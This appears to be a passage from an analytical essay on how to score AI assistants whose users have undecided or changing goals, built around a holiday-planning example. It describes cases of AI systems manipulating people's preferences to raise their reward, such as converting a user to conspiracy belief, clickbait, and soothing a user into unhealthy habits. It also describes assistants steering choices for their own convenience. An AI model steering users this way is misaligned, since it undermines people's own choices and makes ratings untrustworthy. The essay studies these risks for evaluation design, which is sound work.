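Some participants felt that the trained model had "anticipated what I was thinking". They would presumably feel this if they had discovered a wish they already had, but they might also feel it if they had adopted a good suggestion and then thought of it as their own. People in Wu's choice-blindness experiment confidently explained choices they had never made, so we can't tell from the comments which happened here.

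The assumption about backtracking is easier to check. The researchers found a genuine reversal in only 4 of the 75 conversations. In one, a person asked for free verse and later wanted the poem to rhyme. The researchers may have missed some reversals because they checked only those that a language model had flagged.

They also had to decide what counts as a reversal, and they treated it as browsing when a person asked to explore one direction and then said "No, explore the second direction". That seems reasonable, but the traveller's choice of hiking at turn 3 is hard to label because it requires the same judgment. Reversals may also be more common when people plan a holiday they will pay for than when they write a short poem for a study.

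### The May trip in both designs

Suppose a benchmark builder turns the May trip into a test, starting from the traveller's final plan of a quiet coastal village for 600 euros.

| | Written backwards, as in Tack and colleagues | Tree of intents, as in Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1: she asks for a short trip in May | The destination slot already holds "hiking", which she hasn't said | The village is on her tree, but she can't say so yet |
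| Turn 3: she picks hiking | She reveals "hiking" | Impossible, because hiking isn't on the tree |
| Turn 6: she asks for the village | The script has her replace "hiking" with "village" | Possible once the assistant's replies have uncovered that branch |

The backwards design suits a traveller who wanted to hike and then changed her mind, but not one who hadn't decided, because it can only reveal a value already in the slot. The traveller's request at turn 6 is also scripted, so she would drop hiking even if the assistant had planned a perfect hiking trip with no early starts.

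Tack and colleagues would also need a program that can check whether a holiday is the right one. They used maths, database queries, search and code because a program can check the final answer. People do form goals as they work in some of these areas, especially software, but a task with an answer that a program can check leaves less room for goals to develop.

The tree does better at turn 1, since the traveller can state her month and budget but can't say where she wants to go. It fails at turn 3. The simulator would probably treat the hiking plan and the museum plan as near misses, which together add 0.5 to the running total. The threshold is a random number between 0 and 1, so there is an even chance that she starts hinting at something calmer. She can't sincerely choose hiking unless the builder adds a hiking branch to the tree, and then she could never drop it.

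The assistant that suggests the coast straight away does best in this design. It gets full credit because the simulator is built on the assumption that the traveller was always disposed towards the sea. On the construction view, that assumption is wrong for many of the users the design is supposed to represent.

Both designs fix the end point so that the builder can calculate a score. A more realistic traveller might end up happy with either the coast or the mountains, depending on what the assistant showed her. The builder would then have no single finished plan to compare the result with, and would again have to work out what she wanted.

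### Do simulated users behave like people?

Even a simulated user with a clear goal may pursue it differently from a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the simulated user with 451 people in 165 τ-bench tasks and comparing them with 31 language models that played the same customers with the same agent.

Each model received a score out of 100 for how closely it resembled the people. The score averages six parts: style, how the user gives information, how the user handles uncertainty and questions, reactions to errors, how often the agent succeeds, and the ratings the user gives afterwards. For example, GPT-4o used words like "please" and "thanks" in 49.0% of its turns, while people did so in 15.3%. The formula for such a feature is twice the smaller number divided by the sum of the two, so GPT-4o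 gets

2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 0.48, or 48 out of 100.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people compared with each other in the same way scored 92.7. Better general models weren't reliably better at playing users. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. We therefore can't safely assume that the newest models have closed the gap with people.

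The simulated users were generally too cooperative. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When asked for identification, the person playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and when later asked which order it was, answered "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, introduced itself in full sentences, said without being asked that it didn't remember the order number, and thanked the agent for its help. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Agents succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

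Simulators also expressed uncertainty too often or too rarely. People expressed doubt in 7.3% of their turns, GPT-4o in 14.6%, and UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, in 3.0%. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to behave more like a person, for instance by being less forthcoming and expressing uncertainty, it became more realistic in some respects but expressed too much uncertainty, and its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Evaluators who want a simulated user to seem undecided therefore can't just tell it to hesitate more often.

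Participants' verdicts often contradicted τ-bench's pass-or-fail score. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as successes. Their ratings of qualities such as efficiency were almost the same for conversations marked as failures and those marked as successes. The participants weren't necessarily right, since someone may not notice that the agent has exchanged the wrong item. But the score is a poor guide to how satisfied users are.

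Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on 18 retail tasks with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first tested one agent on all 115 retail tasks, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model simulated the user.

Across six levels of difficulty, the agent's success rate with participants in the United States differed from its rate with simulated users by an average of 15.1 percentage points. The gap was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An assistant tuned on simulated users may therefore serve some groups worse than its scores suggest.

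Some of this gap may be due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues set difficulty levels using five simulated runs per task, and the hardest tasks were those that the agent failed in all five. The agent succeeded on 30.8% of these tasks with human users. But even if its true success rate on a task with simulated users were 20%, it would fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). New simulated runs might therefore have succeeded on some of these tasks too.

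### People with assigned goals

In both comparisons, participants received a sheet that told them whom to play and what to ask for, so they weren't working out what they wanted. When the person returning the air purifier wrote "I am not sure", they were unsure which order it was. The sheet had already given them the goal of returning it.

Filtering could also remove conversations in which participants strayed from the assigned goal. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check whether participants had followed their instructions, including the customer's goals, and kept only the conversations that passed. This makes sense for a fair comparison on fixed tasks, but if a participant had seen a nicer pet bed and decided to keep the water bottle after all, the check might well have rejected the conversation as poor role-play.

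Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed the failure to the user alone in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. People were ambiguous, misunderstood the task or did only part of it. These count as user errors only because somebody else decided what the user should want. When the traveller asks for hiking at turn 3 and a village at turn 6, no instruction sheet can show that either request was a mistake.

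So the human score of 92.7 is a fair target for a simulator that plays Mei Davis, but it is weak evidence of how well a simulator could play an undecided traveller. To measure that, researchers would need to observe people planning their own trips. The 75 writers in the DISCOVERLLM study come closer, since they could choose what to write, and private notes like those in ThoughtTrace could show which reactions a realistic user keeps to herself. But even with such data, researchers would need a label for the real goal to check whether a simulated one forms the same way, which is the original difficulty.

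## What should a test of helpfulness or intent alignment score?

An evaluator with a perfect record of what the traveller wanted at every turn of the May trip would still have to decide which turn to score against.

The hiking itinerary she sees at turn 6 fits her first message because it is short, falls in May and costs less than 600 euros. It also fits what she wanted when the assistant wrote it, since she had picked hiking. But moments later she asks for a quiet village on the coast, and the itinerary does not fit that goal. If the village turns out to be dull, she may decide in June that she should have gone hiking, and by that judgment the itinerary would be good again.

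### The choice of date

The date can determine which of two assistants is better. Suppose assistants A and B get these scores, from 0 to 1:

| | Against the first goal | Against the last goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Assistant B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

A scores higher on the first goal and B on the last. Their averages tie only because each goal counts for half. If the first goal counts for 60%, A wins by 0.68 to 0.64. If it counts for 40%, B wins by 0.66 to 0.62. Averaging is therefore not neutral, because the evaluator has still decided how much an abandoned goal should matter.

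The user's first goal is the only one that the assistant can't have influenced, but scoring against it penalizes an assistant for following a change of mind. Her last goal reflects more information, and what she endorses after the trip reflects more still. In Liang and colleagues' marketplace, some purchases that had looked fine at the checkout turned out in hindsight to be bad ones.

It seems fairest to judge a single reply against the user's goal at the time of the reply, so that an assistant isn't marked down because the user later wanted something else. But at turn 1 the traveller had no destination in mind, so the evaluator would have nothing to compare a suggested destination with. This standard also lets an assistant raise its later scores by changing what she wants.

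### Goals that an assistant can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an AI takes a series of actions that can each change the situation, and a fixed reward function gives every step a value. In the paper's version, the value also depends on the person's "cognitive state" (θ), which covers their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge an action. The AI's actions can also change θ.

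Let R(aₜ; θ) be the value of the action at step t to a person in state θ, leaving the surrounding situation out of the notation. Over a conversation of H steps, three of the dates give three different totals:

- first goal: the sum of R(aₜ; θ₀)
- goal at the time: the sum of R(aₜ; θₜ)
- last goal: the sum of R(aₜ; θ_H)

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracies. Bob now values seeing one at −100, but after his conversion he would value each further one at +100. If each conspiracy is scored by Bob's judgment at the time, three in a row total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the scoring favors converting him. If only his final judgment counts, the scoring favors converting him after a single conspiracy.

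Something similar can happen with the May trip, with milder consequences. Suppose the coast is easy to plan, so each reply to a traveller who wants the coast scores 0.9, while each reply about hiking to a traveller who wants to hike scores 0.6. A reply that ignores her interest in hiking and praises the sea scores 0.3, but it persuades her to choose the coast. Over two replies, persuading her and helping her hike both score 1.2. Over three, persuading her scores higher, at 2.1 compared with 1.8.

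Carroll and colleagues model a person who can change from one state to another but can't change back. They prove that if an AI can get a higher average score from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then over a long enough period every optimal strategy involves changing them. Having the AI look only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent this, because some influence raises the score immediately. Clickbait, for instance, gets a click now but reduces trust later.

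Scoring against the first goal creates other problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way, even if he later changes and wants to be left alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his first goal makes him a poet and keeps him one even though he is miserable.

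The paper compares eight standards in all:

| Standard | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock the person in |
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Often rewards changing the person |
| Final | The person at the end | Leaves influence unchecked |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop further |
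| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with the AI barred from altering how they develop | May leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic | The person at the next step only | Still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every version of the person that could come about | May permit only inaction |

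Under the last standard, every version of the person must rate the AI's strategy at least as highly as having the AI do nothing. Offering the traveller two contrasting plans would probably pass, because she loses little by reading them whether she ends up wanting the mountains or the coast. Paying for a non-refundable mountain hut would fail, because a traveller who ends up wanting the coast would rather the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, leaving him alone is the only strategy that passes.

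According to Carroll and colleagues, training on human ratings resembles the final standard because raters judge a response after it has influenced them. A satisfaction survey at the end of a chat has the same weakness.

These examples are small and invented, so they show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would. The model also assumes that the AI knows every version of the person's preferences and how they change, yet even this perfect knowledge doesn't settle which version to serve.

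The model fits the undecided traveller less well, because it gives people a complete set of values at every step. We could represent her as valuing all destinations equally, but then a ten-euro discount on the village would be enough to make her choose it. A discount that small wouldn't decide the matter if she still had to work out whether she needed rest or exercise.

### Evidence from real conversations

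In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They had language models rate how far each conversation could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call these outcomes disempowerment.

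Severe potential for each of the three occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice have little reason to come back and say so.

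The team also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was above average even when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and said so. User ratings seem to reveal bad influence mainly when the user has recognised it.

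This doesn't prove that influence causes good ratings. Users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more neutral reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may like to defer. They also tested a preference model, a program trained to predict which response people would prefer, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering replies. So a developer's finished training signal can be less risky than raw thumbs-up data, but this one did little to prevent disempowering replies.

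The study has limited bearing on the traveller. Sharma and colleagues define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, so they would probably not count an assistant that talked her into a week by the sea. Their rates therefore don't measure how often assistants settle small open questions for people. An earlier experiment they cite, by Jakesch and colleagues, is more relevant. When people wrote with language models that favoured one side of an issue, the opinions in their texts shifted.

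### Help and steering

Influencing a user's choice can also be helpful. The traveller typed a vague request because she wanted ideas, so an assistant that tried not to affect her choice would be no use to her. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence is the main attraction of some systems, such as those that teach or provide therapy. Sharma and colleagues say that changing one's behaviour or deferring to someone else is not disempowering in itself.

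We can't distinguish help from steering by how much a person changed, or by the scores, which can be the same in both cases. Suppose a child would rate piano lessons at −100 today and at +100 once she could play. The arithmetic is the same as in Bob's case, but many people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right standard from the mathematical structure alone.

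A test could instead score whether the person endorses the change. Anthropic uses a similar test for dependence on Claude, accepting reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may be happy never to learn how to write it.

But the influence can also produce the endorsement. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it supports her unhealthy habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied and approves of what it did, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

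The test works better if the person also knows how the change came about. Suppose the traveller is happy with the coast, then learns that the assistant never looked at anything else because the coast was easier to plan. The assistant helped her choose if she doesn't mind, but it probably steered her if she wants to start again.

An evaluator can run part of this test by showing travellers the options an assistant left out and letting them switch at no cost. If 30 in 100 of one assistant's users switch, compared with 5 in 100 of another's, the first assistant probably left out options that mattered. Some people will switch just because an option is new, so comparing the two rates is more informative than looking at either one alone.

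An evaluator can also check the conversation itself for whether the assistant told the truth, showed a fair range of options, and treated its own suggestion as the user's decision. For example, "Since you've chosen hiking" is false if the user only wrote "maybe hiking?"

### Alternatives to a single label

Evaluators have several ways to score a reply without treating the user's goal as complete. Three possible replies to the traveller's first message show how these methods differ. One offers a fishing village for 580 euros. Another offers a hiking plan and a museum plan, both under 600. A third offers a coastal villa for 900. An evaluator who uses the traveller's choice at turn 6 as the label gives the village full marks and the other two nothing.

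With **dated labels**, the evaluator records a separate label for each turn, scores each reply against its own turn's label, and averages the scores. The label for turn 1 is "short, May, 600 euros, destination open". The village passes, as do the hiking and museum plans, but the villa fails.

This requires many labels, and asking for them can prompt the traveller to make decisions. It also amounts to the real-time standard, so an assistant can still improve its later scores by changing her mind.

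A rubric that users revise as they work is a more detailed kind of dated label. In iRULER, a writing tool from Bai and colleagues, a text gets a level for each criterion and the user can weight the criteria. In one example, a text at level 2 of 5 for creativity and level 3 for three other criteria scores 56 out of 100 when creativity counts for 20%. If the writer raised that weight to 50%, the same text would score 50. Grading can itself change people's criteria, so an evaluator needs to store each score with the version of the rubric that produced it.

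**A set of acceptable goals.** A reply passes if it fits at least one goal on a list, such as hiking, museums or the coast, each within the budget. The village and the pair of plans both pass. This rule takes little effort to apply once the list exists, and it doesn't penalize an assistant for failing to guess a choice that nobody had made.

But the rule is lenient. It gives the same mark to a reply that offers one destination as to a reply that offers several, so it can't detect steering. Somebody also has to write the list, and they may include goals the user has already ruled out without saying so.

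**A probability for each goal.** The evaluator scores the reply against every goal and weights the results:

score = the sum of P(goal) × score against that goal

Suppose 100 people sent the traveller's message, and 40 ended up choosing the coast, 35 hiking and 25 museums. A single plan scores 1 if it matches the person's choice. A pair of plans scores 0.9 rather than 1 if either matches, because the person has more to read. On average, the coastal village scores 0.40, the pair of hiking and museum plans scores 0.9 × (0.35 + 0.25) = 0.54, and the villa scores 0 because it breaks the budget.

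This rule gives credit for covering several possibilities, but its weights are hard to estimate, and they describe travellers as a group rather than any one traveller. The rule also favours popular destinations. If an assistant can offer only one plan, it scores best by sending everyone to the sea, which will make the sea more popular in the next round of data.

The evaluator can score only the settled requirements, dividing the number a reply meets by the total. The traveller has settled on a short trip, in May, for 600 euros. The village and the pair of plans each score 3 out of 3, and the villa scores 2 out of 3. After turn 6, the list also includes "quiet" and "coast".

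These scores are easy to defend because anyone can check a price against a budget. But they leave out much of what makes a reply good, and they still depend on finding out which requirements the user has decided on but not stated.

Even a settled preference may not apply to a particular request. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. The request and a remembered preference are the same in both situations, but the preference should guide only one of the two answers. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. In the second version, the user's wristband has only enough credit for the self-serve urn, and Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop.

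Eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, gave two appropriate answers in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the pairs that counted. In 71.0% to 92.0% of those pairs, the model used the preference both times. If the traveller had hiked every spring for ten years, an assistant with a memory might keep suggesting mountain trips, and an evaluator might wrongly list hiking as settled.

Lu and colleagues excluded pairs in which an answer offered both possibilities without committing to either, such as "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company". This suits their purpose because the situation already determines which option is appropriate. If a benchmark of open goals used the same rule, it would exclude many of the best replies.

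An evaluator can also score the assistant's conduct while the goal is open, by counting how many applicable rules it follows. For the first reply, the rules might be to stay within the stated budget, to show more than one kind of trip, and not to present a guess as her decision. The pair of plans follows all three, the village two, and the villa one. Later in the conversation, another rule would be to ask before paying for anything non-refundable.

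OpenAI already scores its models on conduct. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) turned 225 clauses of the company's Model Spec into 596 short test conversations, each with a rubric for compliance. In one, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The user's wish is clear, but only a single haiku complies, so a compliance score can be high even when users don't get what they want.

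GPT-5 Thinking graded every response from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the tests and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, the highest rate of the six models. Because GPT-5 Thinking was also grading itself, its grading may be biased towards its own reading of the rules, although the researchers checked the rubrics against human judgments. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the tests are simple and not weighted by importance or by how often such cases occur.

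Outsiders have run similar audits. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on an earlier version of Claude's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%.

Applying rules about conduct takes less work than writing a label for every user, but the rules can reward an assistant for following a routine that doesn't help the user. If the traveller wanted a fishing village all along, the hiking and museum plans get full marks even though they waste her time. The rule about showing several kinds of trip should apply only if she is undecided, which the evaluator can't tell from her first message.

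The six rules disagree about which reply is best:

| Scoring rule | Village, 580 euros | Hiking and museum plans | Villa, 900 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at turn 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dated label for turn 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Set of acceptable goals | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability for each goal | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Settled parts | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Conduct | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |

All the rules rank the villa last or joint last. For an undecided user, combining the last two rules looks most defensible. The evaluator would fail any reply that breaks a settled requirement and rank the rest by conduct. The evaluator then wouldn't have to invent a destination for turn 1, and an assistant would get no credit for supplying one itself.

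### What developers and theorists want assistants to serve

Developers' accounts of a good assistant give another reason not to use a single label. Anthropic wants Claude to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want different arguments. Claude should also respect standards that users might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as keeping a program in the same programming language. Even an honest and thorough survey of users could therefore miss some of what Anthropic counts as being helpful.

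This account also combines what the user is asking for now with their long-term wellbeing and what they would later endorse on reflection. A reply can do well on the first and badly on the other two, so combining them into a single helpfulness score means trading them off.

Most of this guidance helps when users have settled on what they want but haven't said it. When a user is undecided, other parts of the constitution matter more, such as its respect for the user's right to make decisions within their own life and its warning against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

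OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec now has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what people want.

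In the May trip request, faithfulness to intent and human agency apply to different parts. An assistant can be faithful to the budget of 600 euros, but the user has no intended destination. Agency is more useful for that part of the request. The company describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and it favours offering two contrasting plans over one persuasive plan.

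Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A user who has no firm wish and would happily accept the first suggestion is one such case, because nobody in the conversation will complain.

OpenAI also limits how far its models should pursue an idea of the good on their own. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and that models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, partly out of respect for human autonomy. This leaves an assistant less room to decide that the traveller needs a rest.

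Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would drop preferences as the target altogether. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences don't capture the content of people's values, and that some values may not be measurable on a common scale. They propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and say the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

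Travel agents have a role of this kind. We can call an agent good or bad before the client has chosen a destination, by asking whether she listened, kept to the budget and disclosed her commission. Scoring conduct fits this view best. But a good travel agent also finds out what the client wants and books it, so the standards of the role depend partly on the client's preferences. An evaluator who takes this approach still needs information about the client, such as the budget.

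Sharma and colleagues similarly think that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgment for the user's can disempower them even if its judgment is sound. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can define the best way to help a person whose preferences change, but note that people help each other acceptably without such a definition.

### From scores to claims about alignment

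High scores on current tests support narrower claims than "aligned with the user's intent". A model that does well on τ-bench can reach a goal that someone else wrote in full. A model that does well in Tack and colleagues' conversations can keep track of scripted changes that lead to a fixed last turn. High user ratings show that people were pleased at the time of rating. High compliance with the Model Spec shows that a model follows OpenAI's rules in short, simple conversations.

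The search experiments showed that comparisons are often more reliable than absolute scores, but even a reliable ranking only shows which assistant served the labelled goals better.

Intent alignment, in Christiano's sense, is about what an assistant is trying to do. Suppose one assistant tries to give the traveller what she wants and another tries to finish with as little work as possible. If she wants the coast and the coast is easy to plan, both send her to the same village and get the same score. An evaluator can distinguish them only when the two aims lead to different replies.

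An undecided user, such as a traveller choosing a destination, is useful for this because she will go along with a range of suggestions. The evaluator could give the assistant two search tools that always work, one for coastal trips that returns a full plan in one step and one for inland trips that takes ten steps. For another group of travellers, the evaluator would swap the step counts. The traveller's message stays the same in both groups, and nobody has to label her destination.

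If the assistant offers only the coast to 60 of 100 travellers when the coast is easy to search, and to 30 of 100 when it is hard, convenience is affecting what it suggests. The reason could be innocent, such as saving people a wait, so the evaluator should make both searches take the same time. Even if the two shares are equal, the assistant may still be pursuing something other than the travellers' wishes, such as a thumbs-up. To test for that, the evaluator would have to vary which destination earns the better rating.
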